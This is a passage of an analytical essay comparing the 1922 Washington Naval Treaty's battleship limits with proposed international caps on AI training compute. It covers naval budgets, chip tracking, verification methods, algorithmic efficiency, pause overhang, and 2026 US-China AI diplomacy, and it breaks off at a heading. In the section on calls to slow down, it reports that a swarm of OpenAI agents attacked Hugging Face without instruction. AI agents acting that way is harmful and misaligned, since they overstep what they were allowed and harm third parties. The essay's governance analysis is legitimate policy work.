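The limits saved money, although most of the fall in naval spending after the First World War came before the treaty. They also stopped a battleship race. Between the signing in February 1922 and January 1937, Britain laid down only two battleships, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, and the United States and Japan laid down none. There is little evidence that the limits delayed war. When Japan attacked in December 1941, the United States and Britain were short of ships in the Pacific, mainly because of the war in Europe and because they had been slow to build.

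### How much of the saving came from the treaty?

| Budget | Before the treaty | 1922–23 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| British navy | £156.5m in 1919–20, £80.8m in 1921–22 | £56.2m | £55.7m in 1924–25, £56.9m planned in 1929 |
| Japanese navy | 499m yen in 1921–22 | 394m yen | 404m yen in 1933 |
| American army and navy | $2,581m in 1920–21, $929m in 1921–22 | $680m | $647m in 1923–24 |

Three-quarters of the fall in British naval spending between 1919–20 and 1922–23 came before the treaty could affect it. The treaty accounts for at most the remaining £25 million, and the government's committee on spending cuts would probably have cut part of that anyway. By 1924 the navy cost less in real terms than before the war. Hansard's *Naval expenditure international* gives £48.7 million for 1913–14, and prices had since risen by about three-quarters.

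Britain also avoided some costs that never appeared in a budget. The *Nelson* cost about £7.5 million. At the same price per ton, the four 48,000-ton battlecruisers planned in 1921 would have cost about £42 million. Subtracting the cost of the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, which Britain built instead, leaves a saving of roughly £27 million, or half of one year's naval budget.

The case that the treaty saved money is stronger for Japan, which was in the middle of its eight-eight shipbuilding programme. According to Warshipsresearch's *Japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022), which draws on a Dutch naval file, the government planned to spend 479 million yen on the navy in 1922–23, but cut this to 394 million in November 1921, the month the conference opened. The finance minister said the cut would not affect the eight-eight programme, but the Dutch naval staff did not believe him. The Auckland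 Star's *Japanese Navy* (July 1922) reported that dropping planned ships would save 38 million yen in the first year.

The navy took about 32 per cent of Japan's budget in 1921–22, 27 per cent the next year and 15 per cent in 1931. By 1936, with the limits still in force, its share was back above 25 per cent. The treaties could hold down spending only while the government wanted to economise.

American military spending fell by $1.65 billion in the year to June 1922, but the powers signed the treaty only five months before that year ended. The United States still spent more on its navy than Britain did. Hansard's *Expenditure international comparison* lists an estimate of $322 million for the American navy in 1924, roughly £73 million at that year's exchange rate, and £55.7 million for the British navy.

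France and Italy are harder to judge from their budgets, because their currencies were losing value. Between the armistice and January 1930, total warship tonnage fell by 26 per cent in France, 18 per cent in Italy and half in Britain, according to figures in Hansard's *Naval armaments*. It rose by 10 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in Japan, so the limits did not shrink every navy.

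### What if the conference had failed?

Hughes's schedules can be used to estimate the fleets that might have existed without a treaty. The table is based on the assumption that each navy would still have scrapped the old ships he listed.

| Case | United States, tons | Britain, tons | Japan, tons | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limits | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
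| All three finish the new ships on Hughes's list | 1,118,650 | 776,450 | 588,800 | 53% |
| Congress pays for only the three most advanced ships; the others finish theirs | 598,450 | 776,450 | 588,800 | 98% |
| All three stop, except that Japan keeps the *Mutsu* | 500,650 | 604,450 | 333,500 | 67% |

The United States would have gained most from a naval race if Congress had paid for it. A contemporary American newspaper column, *Naval Department*, predicted that the US navy would be twice as strong as Japan's by 1924. Hoffman estimates that without a treaty Japan would have had 55 per cent of American strength, and calls the difference from the treaty's 60 per cent comparatively insignificant. The British Admiralty expected Japan to do better, because it counted the eight ships Japan had not yet begun. It forecast that by 1928 the United States would have 24 modern capital ships, Japan 16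 and Britain 13.

If Congress would have refused to fund the ships anyway, the treaty was an excellent bargain for the United States, which gave up ships it would not have finished and got Japan to stop building too. But Japan might not have finished its ships either. When the American invitation arrived, Katō Tomosaburō said that there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and that he wanted to scrap the plan.

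The arms control analyst Bruce Berkowitz argued in *Calculated Risks* (1987) that domestic politics would have stopped the race anyway, so the treaty may have been irrelevant. John Maurer replies in Goldstein and Maurer's collection that the American navy wanted to complete its 1916 programme under any agreement and Britain expected to build at least eight new ships, so an agreement that let all three fleets grow seemed more likely than one that scrapped ships. Delay would also have made cancellation harder. Maurer estimates that another year's work would have left seven of the largest American ships more than half finished.

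Maurer has the better case, because tight budgets can delay ships without cancelling them. The treaty made the three governments stop building at the same time, so none had to rely on the others running out of money.

The historian Corelli Barnett called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history" and thought Britain would have done better to build warships and keep its alliance with Japan. The Admiralty's own forecast makes this doubtful, since Britain would have been third in modern capital ships without the treaty. A fleet able to defend the Empire against Japan would also have been expensive. Admiral Jellicoe estimated in 1919 that keeping one in the Pacific would cost £14 million a year, a quarter of the whole navy's annual cost later in the 1920s.

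### Did the limits delay war?

Lloyd George feared that a naval race would poison relations with the United States, as the race before 1914 had with Germany. Maurer credits the conference with preventing a cold war between the two countries, though he thinks a real war was unlikely because both were democracies. The treaty probably did more to improve relations than to prevent a war.

Japan's defence policy began to describe war with the United States as inevitable at about the time the treaty took effect. Sadao Asada called this a "supreme irony", because the treaty had left neither navy able to attack the other across the Pacific. The treaty's freeze on Pacific bases may have made an early war less attractive, but Japan is not known to have dropped any plan for war in the 1920s because of it. The war of 1941 grew out of Japan's war in China, which the naval limits did nothing to prevent.

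Roger Dingman writes in his U.S. Naval Institute history that historians now generally agree that the limits reduced spending and improved relations, but depended on international conditions that turned hostile in the 1930s. He cites Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1993) for a summary of the theoretical dispute over whether arms limits can work alone or also need a political settlement. The interwar record gives some support to both sides, since the fleet limits lasted five years longer than the settlement over China but could not restore it.

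### The case that the limits delayed rearmament

Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the best-known history of the US Navy in the Second World War, thought the navy would have been better prepared without any of the treaties. Maurer defends the 1922 agreement but thinks Britain and the United States made "a serious strategic blunder" in the 1930s by trying to preserve the system instead of treating its collapse as a warning.

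Maurer and Maurer add that Roosevelt kept American building low even after Japan walked out of the talks in 1936, because he hoped it would return. Construction times support this criticism. The *North Carolina* took 41 months to build, so more battleships begun in 1937 could have been ready by the summer of 1941. The next American class, begun in 1939, was not ready until 1942.

*Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow, 2022) widens the criticism to arms control in general. Matthew Costlow, a former Pentagon official, draws these lessons:

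- Agreements usually ratify decisions that governments have already made.
- A country's capacity to build weapons matters as well as the weapons it has.
- Agreements do not usually improve relations between hostile powers.
- Limits on one weapon push competition into others.
- An agreement can discourage rearmament that it does not forbid, and so weaken deterrence.

The second lesson has good evidence behind it. During the conference, navy leaders in Tokyo told Katō Tomosaburō that Japan "cannot compete with the United States numerically", so they accepted less than 70 per cent. The cruiser programmes showed that the fourth is also right, though the new competition was smaller. The first is too strong, because the governments had decided to save money but not to scrap the ships they were building. Costlow quotes Maurer in support of the fifth lesson, but Maurer's reply to Berkowitz counts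 against the first.

The fifth lesson depends on what politicians expected from later conferences. Costlow cites the historian Geoffrey Till, who found that the Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more carriers while ministers hoped for further cuts. Robert Kaufman, in *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), argues that Congress similarly hesitated to fund ships it might have to scrap under the next treaty. He also argues that American restraint may have tempted Japan to race.

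The vote for fifteen heavy cruisers after the Geneva talks failed supports Kaufman's point about Congress. But navies also used the limits as targets when they asked for money, so the limits' effect on budgets probably varied with the prospects for the next agreement.

### Japan's window in 1941

The most serious charge against the limits is that they gave Japan a reason to attack when it did. The treaties had kept the American fleet small, and the United States was slow to expand it afterwards. Japan started building early and was therefore relatively strong by 1941. It would lose that advantage once the United States finished the ships in its huge 1940 building programme, so Japan's leaders could fight soon or accept permanent inferiority.

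Japanese records support this account. A paper prepared for the government's conference of 6 September 1941 warned that American naval preparedness would "surpass the naval power of our Empire after next autumn", and that Japan would then have to give in to the United States and Britain without a fight.

In March 1941 *Navies of Six Powers*, a press survey, listed 17 battleships, 12 aircraft carriers, 54 cruisers, 200 destroyers and 80 submarines building or on order for the United States. It also credited Japan with at least three new battleships and three "pocket battleships". Japan had launched only the *Yamato* and the *Musashi*, which were much larger than the survey indicated.

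The argument explains the timing of the attack better than the decision to fight. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, which also gave Japan a deadline. Faster American building in 1937 might have deterred Japan, but it might also have caused the same fear of falling behind, only a few years earlier. A stronger case against the limits would need Japanese records showing that the navy would have advised against war if the Americans had started building sooner.

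### The fleets of 1941

On 1 May 1941 Japan had 10 battleships, 7 aircraft carriers and 18 heavy cruisers, while the whole American navy had 16, 6 and 18. More than four years after the limits lapsed, Japan had caught up in carriers and heavy cruisers, which took less time to build, but it still had only 63 per cent as many battleships as the United States.

The balance in the Pacific was much closer. The United States kept nine battleships and three carriers there, and Britain had one battleship, so the two sides had ten battleships each. This local balance differed from the national totals mostly because of the war in the Atlantic.

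Finishing the 1916 programme would have given the United States many more battleships in 1941, but they would have been nearly twenty years old. The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* would have been battlecruisers instead of carriers. Given what Japanese aircraft did to the old battleships at Pearl Harbor, more such ships would probably have helped little.

The limits also affected how the navies prepared to fight. The U.S. Naval Institute history argues that the limits encouraged American officers to improve carriers and submarines and to plan an advance without fortified bases. British admirals relied too heavily on battleships and Singapore. Japanese admirals focused on the fleet ratio they wanted for one decisive battle and neglected intelligence and the protection of merchant ships from submarines.

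### Who held back American building?

Hoffman makes the main defence of the treaties, arguing that without them the Western navies would have been no larger and Japan would have gone further ahead. Between 1923 and 1932 the US Congress authorised only one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, fewer than the treaties allowed, and President Hoover did not ask for any new ships. The United States could also have fortified Hawaii but spent almost nothing on doing so, and in 1936 its carrier fleet was still more than 50,000 tons below the limit.

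He is convincing about the Depression years, when Congress cut construction money entirely, but less so about the later 1920s. He treats the budgets of that period as independent of the treaties, and Kaufman's evidence suggests they were not.

The ratio did hold Japan back in battleships. According to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, American battleships in the early 1930s had about 80 per cent more heavy guns than Japan's and could fire 73 per cent more weight of shell. Katō Tomosaburō had defended the ratio to his colleagues by arguing that it limited two much richer countries. Each side could therefore see the ratio as a restraint on the other, and it did restrain each of them at different times.

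### Did the treaties favour the first to leave?

A common objection to arms limits is that the country most willing to abandon them can prepare in secret while the others comply. If that happened here, Japan should have built much more than its rivals after it gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. Battleships are the clearest test. The table uses official weights for British and American ships and true weights for Japanese ones.

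| Battleships laid down | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934–36 | None | None | None |
| 1937–38 | 5 (175,000 tons) | 2 (70,000 tons) | 2 (about 128,000 tons) |
| 1939 to December 1941 | 3 (about 120,000 tons) | 8 (320,000 tons) | 2 (about 128,000 tons) |

Japan gained an early lead in tonnage over the United States, but not over Britain, and lost it once American building sped up. Over the whole period, Japan laid down about two-thirds as much battleship tonnage as the United States, and it never finished the last two ships as battleships.

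Figures for smaller ships also give little support to the objection. In July 1937, seven months after the limits lapsed, the British Commonwealth had about 570,000 tons of warships under construction, and the United States had 347,000 tons building or about to be ordered, according to Hansard (1937). *Bigger Navies* reported an American summary that listed only two carriers, four cruisers, 14 destroyers and three submarines for Japan. These ships totaled roughly 80,000 tons at their declared weights and probably little more than 100,000 at their true weights.

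Japan had an advantage because it had built up to its limits earlier. In the same summary, its fleet totalled about 70 per cent of American tonnage, more than the roughly 64 per cent the treaties had allowed overall, because the American fleet was still well below its own limits. Japan's secret preparations also helped, especially the cruisers designed to take bigger guns. But Japan gained only a few years by leaving the treaties first, because the United States could build far more once Congress paid for it.

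## Can computing power be counted and checked as warship tonnage was?

Governments could probably find the largest AI data centres about as easily as the naval powers counted battleships. Finding small groups of chips, or checking what any chips are doing, would be harder, and many of the tools needed do not exist yet. The greatest difference is that battleship designs improved over decades, while the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls severalfold each year. A fixed cap would quickly become less restrictive unless governments kept lowering it or also restricted research.

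### What training compute measures

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well. The chips do this with simple arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations, which an outsider can estimate from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

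Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low precision. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would cap computing power because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training a model. They would rather limit what the model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that in advance. Hughes's experts chose tonnage for a similar reason, as a measurable stand-in for fighting strength. Computing power also depends on expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make, and the most advanced models need thousands of them.

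### The draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition open to all countries. It sets these limits:

| Operations used in training | What the draft does |
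|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Allows training without a report |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Requires a report in advance, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Bans training |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Bans training |

The ban would have covered some models of the time, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. A parallel online draft, *Article IV*, is looser in the middle band, where a developer could go ahead if the inspecting agency did not answer within 30 days.

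The draft would also have governments track chips. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and move these groups, and would then update a register of them every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

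Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 treaty as a precedent for setting a cap below existing levels, noting that it named the ships to be scrapped. They also cite its inventories of capital ships as a precedent for the chip register. They caution that earlier treaties show that governments can agree to such terms, but not that the terms would work for AI.

Listing ships by name worked in 1922 because a battleship was a single large object that its owner could sink or cut up. A chip with a serial number is a fair equivalent, but a trained model is a file that people can copy. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download many of them. The draft therefore leaves old models in use and limits only their further training.

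It also leaves the chips intact, so a country could break out of the agreement quickly. By the formula above, 100,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A navy that left the treaty system needed more than three years to build a battleship. The authors accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI.

Tonnage and training compute compare as follows:

| Test | Battleship tonnage | Training compute |
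|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Ships were easy to count but hard to weigh | Large data centres are easy to find, but small ones and the work inside them are not |
| Link to capability | Rough, since old and new ships counted the same | Rough, since training methods differ greatly |
| Speed of change | Slow enough for a 20-year replacement age | Compute needed for the same ability falls about three to six times a year |
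| Scope for substitution | Cruisers, carriers, torpedoes and aircraft | Better algorithms, other kinds of training, and more computing when a model is in use |

### Finding the chips and checking their work

Scher and his co-authors think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

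This is a problem for their own cap. A hidden group of 100 H100s could do 10^24 operations in about four months, and 1,000 could do it in 12 days. To reach 10^26 in four months, a developer would need about 10,000. A lower cap is harder to police because a cheat needs fewer chips to break it. The draft's 16-chip rule is meant to solve this, but governments would have to enforce it on groups of chips they might not be able to find.

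Inspectors who found the chips would still need to know whether their owner was training a new model or running an old one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into checking the uses that an owner declares and ruling out uses that it hides. They propose six largely independent methods:

- security features inside the chips that record what they have done;
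- devices that intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work;
- sensors that measure, for example, electricity use, combined with repeating parts of the declared work to see if the results match;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal or convincing they are. The three technical methods could be more precise. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until researchers make substantial progress, since engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. Their scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it would not verify compliance with a 16-chip rule.

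Daley objects that better monitoring also exposes more secrets, a problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control generally and that he thinks AI makes worse. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size. To check compliance, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal which sites do military work, how fast the country could expand its computing in a crisis, and how a company organises its most valuable process. AI tools would help the inspecting country draw these conclusions, perhaps years later from stored records.

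Daley expects a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. His remedy is "filterability", which means designing each check to reveal only whether the inspected country is complying, and to let that country audit what left the site. He says nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state.

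The naval powers avoided much of this problem by watching each other's ships from outside, but this left the ships' weight largely unchecked. Watching a data centre from outside would leave a larger gap, because observers could tell how big the site was but not what anyone was training there.

### How fast a fixed cap would loosen

Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn computing into ability. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked how much computing was needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen by a factor of 44, which means that algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year.

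Later estimates for language models are higher. Scher and his co-authors use a figure of three times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve σ:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The equation puts models that never took the same test on one scale, which the researchers used to estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. They acknowledge that a single number for capability is a simplification, because some models are better at code and others at images.

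If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap allows g^t times as much effective computing after t years. The table shows the effect on a cap of 10^24 operations after three years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations that would have bought the same ability at the start | Cap needed to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | about 5 × 10^24 | about 2 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
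| 6 times | 2.16 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the fixed cap would after three years allow models that had once needed 216 times as much computing. To prevent this, governments would have to lower the cap to 4.6 × 10^21 operations, which 16 H100s could do in less than four days. The cap would then apply to groups of chips that the draft does not monitor. Naval designers also improved their ships within fixed limits, but not by a factor of 216 in three years.

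Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable models anywhere. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it didn't slow its research.

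California and New York use 10^26 operations as a threshold for safety rules on advanced AI. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it trained most of that year's Claude models with less than this, so the laws could miss some of the strongest models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. He believed the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most rivals because it trains more efficiently, which makes the disclosure harder to dismiss as self-serving.

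The disclosure started an argument on the forum LessWrong. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its largest ones might have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that 2026 methods could reproduce it with 10^26.

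If Nesov is right, a cap of 10^24 would still rule out such a model by a factor of 100. But algorithms improving sixfold a year would close that gap in about two years and seven months. Nesov's claim is therefore a bigger problem for thresholds near 10^26 than for the draft's cap, although it also means the draft's cap would work on its own for less time.

### What developers could do instead

A developer facing a cap on training could work on whatever the cap did not count, as navies did with cruisers and carriers.

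In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan answered that this leaves out the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. 机器之心 reported that OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while GPT-4.5 had a better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, despite o3's higher score. Kaplan also warned that developers would respond with more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase high scores in unwanted ways.

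A cap on training compute avoids this fault if it counts both stages, as the draft does. Such a cap does not count the computing a model uses after training, when it works through a user's problem. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities this way without another training run. He still considers training compute reasonable to monitor for now, but not permanently.

The draft deals with better algorithms by banning the research that produces them. Developers training models in the middle band could use only approved methods, and governments would watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do frontier research. The naval treaties, by contrast, left designers free to improve ships within the limits. A research ban would be much harder to check than a register of chips, because a researcher can have a useful idea without using a data centre.

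Testing ideas does take computing power, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same labour, a tenfold cut in research compute would slow algorithmic progress to about 35 per cent of its previous pace. If the yearly growth rate fell in that proportion, three years of progress would make algorithms about 7 times more efficient instead of 216. The exponents are uncertain, and AI systems that do research could replace some of the lost computing with extra labour. But the model gives a good reason to limit a developer's total supply of chips as well as the size of each training run.

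### The case against counting at all

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. They see AI as a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, energy and skilled people. The same model can draft a legal document or help design a protein, and an inspector's inventory would be the same in either case.

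Dodge and Hochberg point to American controls on chip exports as a sign that a treaty would work badly. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet. They would rather the United States and its allies denied China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access without a treaty.

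The naval record supports part of this argument. AI chips have civilian uses, as did the aircraft that the 1922 treaty left unlimited, whereas battleships had none.

Their example of the versatile model is a better argument against limiting how people use AI than against limiting how much computing goes into training it. They also cannot consistently hold that chips are impossible to track, because their own policy depends on tracking chips, including those already in circulation. They can fairly say that export controls need only make chips scarce in China, while a cap needs proof that a government is not hiding a few hundred chips.

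### Would a pause store up sudden growth?

Some critics of a pause in AI development fear an "overhang", in which chips keep improving during the pause and developers can suddenly train much larger models when it ends. Safety researchers might then have less time to study each new level of ability than if there had been no pause.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by a burst of growth as better inputs became available. He found one partial case, the land speed record. It hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Then drivers put jet engines in cars, and the record rose very fast for two years, though not quite to its earlier trend.

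Heninger suggested reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers move elsewhere while it lasts. Makers of the key input also lose a customer, so the input improves more slowly.

In reply, a commenter cited the US Navy, whose tonnage grew nearly sixfold after years of treaty limits, from about 1.96 million in 1940 to 11.27 million in 1945. Counting each small escort carrier as 30 per cent of a full-sized one, the commenter calculated that the navy's carrier strength had grown more than eightfold. Aircraft had kept improving throughout the treaty years, just as chips would during a pause.

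Heninger checked tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States and possibly Italy, but for no other great power. He stopped trusting the data after talking to the writer of Naval Gazing. The data mixed warships with support ships, and ships in service with ships in reserve. They gave the wrong years for when the last battleship retired and the first nuclear submarine entered service, and some totals seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. He knew of no data for the period accurate even to within a factor of two.

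Better data might not settle the matter, because a navy's size depends more on the threat of war than on technology. The dates support this view. American battleship building picked up slowly after the limits lapsed, and the great expansion came after the fall of France. Britain started sooner, but a shortage of gun mountings held it back, which fits Heninger's point about inputs that lose their main customer.

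AI chipmaking might not suffer in the same way. The draft agreement would let people go on using existing models, so chipmakers would still have customers and a reason to improve their products, as makers of aircraft engines did between the wars but makers of heavy gun mountings did not. So an overhang is more likely for AI than the battleship record suggests, especially if a pause limited only the size of training runs and let chipmaking and research on algorithms continue.

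## Would today's AI powers accept a ceiling, and on what terms?

By early December 2026 neither the United States nor China had offered to accept a ceiling on the computing power used to train AI. The heads of several leading American AI companies had called for slower development, and the two governments had begun to discuss AI safety, but none of the announced commitments limited chips or training. The naval treaties show that a weaker power can accept an unequal limit if it expects to do worse in a race and gets something valuable in return. China may not expect to do worse in a race, and the United States has offered it little in return for a limit.

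### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on safety. He proposed three steps:

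1. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that slowing down did not mean halting the training of models.

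Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, replied that "Dario is right". Kathy Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) says in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the head of Google DeepMind also agreed, but that Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

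Both governments rejected the idea. President Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*). A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the proposals "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Leicht and Singer (2026) considered how long these positions might last. Singer thought China's might change once its own companies saw evidence of catastrophic risks in their models.

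### The accord of 29 September

Later that month Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company promised four layers of control:

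- internal checks on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking;
- an internal team to make sure that those checks work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no way of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

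The accord provides for outside auditors, which no interwar naval treaty did, but it sets no ceiling for them to enforce. A company could comply fully while training larger models as fast as it liked. As a limit on competition, the accord is closer to the nonbinding Hague resolutions of 1899 and 1907 than to the interwar treaties.

In November, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law that would include "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

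### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. According to China's account of the talks, summarised in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse.

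Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how this would work more than a week after the meeting.

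The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not said what they might limit. They are therefore at an earlier stage than the naval powers were on the first day of the Washington conference, when Hughes named the ships he wanted to scrap.

### The two bargaining positions

| | Battleships, November 1921 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's strength | The United States was building 15 capital ships, more than Britain and Japan together | China produces about 4% as much AI computing as the United States, and its models are some 6 to 12 months behind |
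| Leader's offer | To scrap all 15 | None |
| What the weaker side could gain | An end to American building, and a freeze on American bases near Japan | Possibly easier access to chips, but BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its export limits just before the Shenzhen meeting |
| Who owns what the deal would limit | Governments | Mostly companies |

The AI figures come from Mahmood's (2026) newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*. The 4 per cent figure understates the computing power China can use because most of that power, according to Mahmood, comes from American chips that Chinese companies have smuggled in or rent remotely.

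Hughes made his offer from a position of strength, and an American president could do the same today. Such an offer would probably be popular, since 55 per cent of Americans in a September poll thought slowing AI would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump objects that China would catch up. If the American lead is seven months and China kept its present speed, a complete American halt would eliminate that lead in seven months.

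China might not keep up that speed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This makes an American slowdown less risky than Trump suggests, but the size of the difference depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models, which is hard to measure from outside.

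American motives also invite suspicion. The critic Dave Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A Chinese official could say the same of the United States, especially as Amodei wants to keep the export controls on chips and presents a slowdown as compatible with the American lead. Katō Kanji had similar suspicions in 1921, but he could see that Hughes was offering to destroy more tonnage than anyone else.

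The type of cap would matter a great deal to China. A ceiling on the size of each training run, such as the 10^24 operations that Scher and his co-authors propose, treats countries equally on paper, as the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship did. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would be more like the 5:5:3 ratio, but would hold China to a much smaller share of the American total than the 60 per cent Japan was allowed. China could accept a ceiling on training runs without conceding inferior status, although the country with more chips could still run more experiments and serve more users.

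### A threat to throttle

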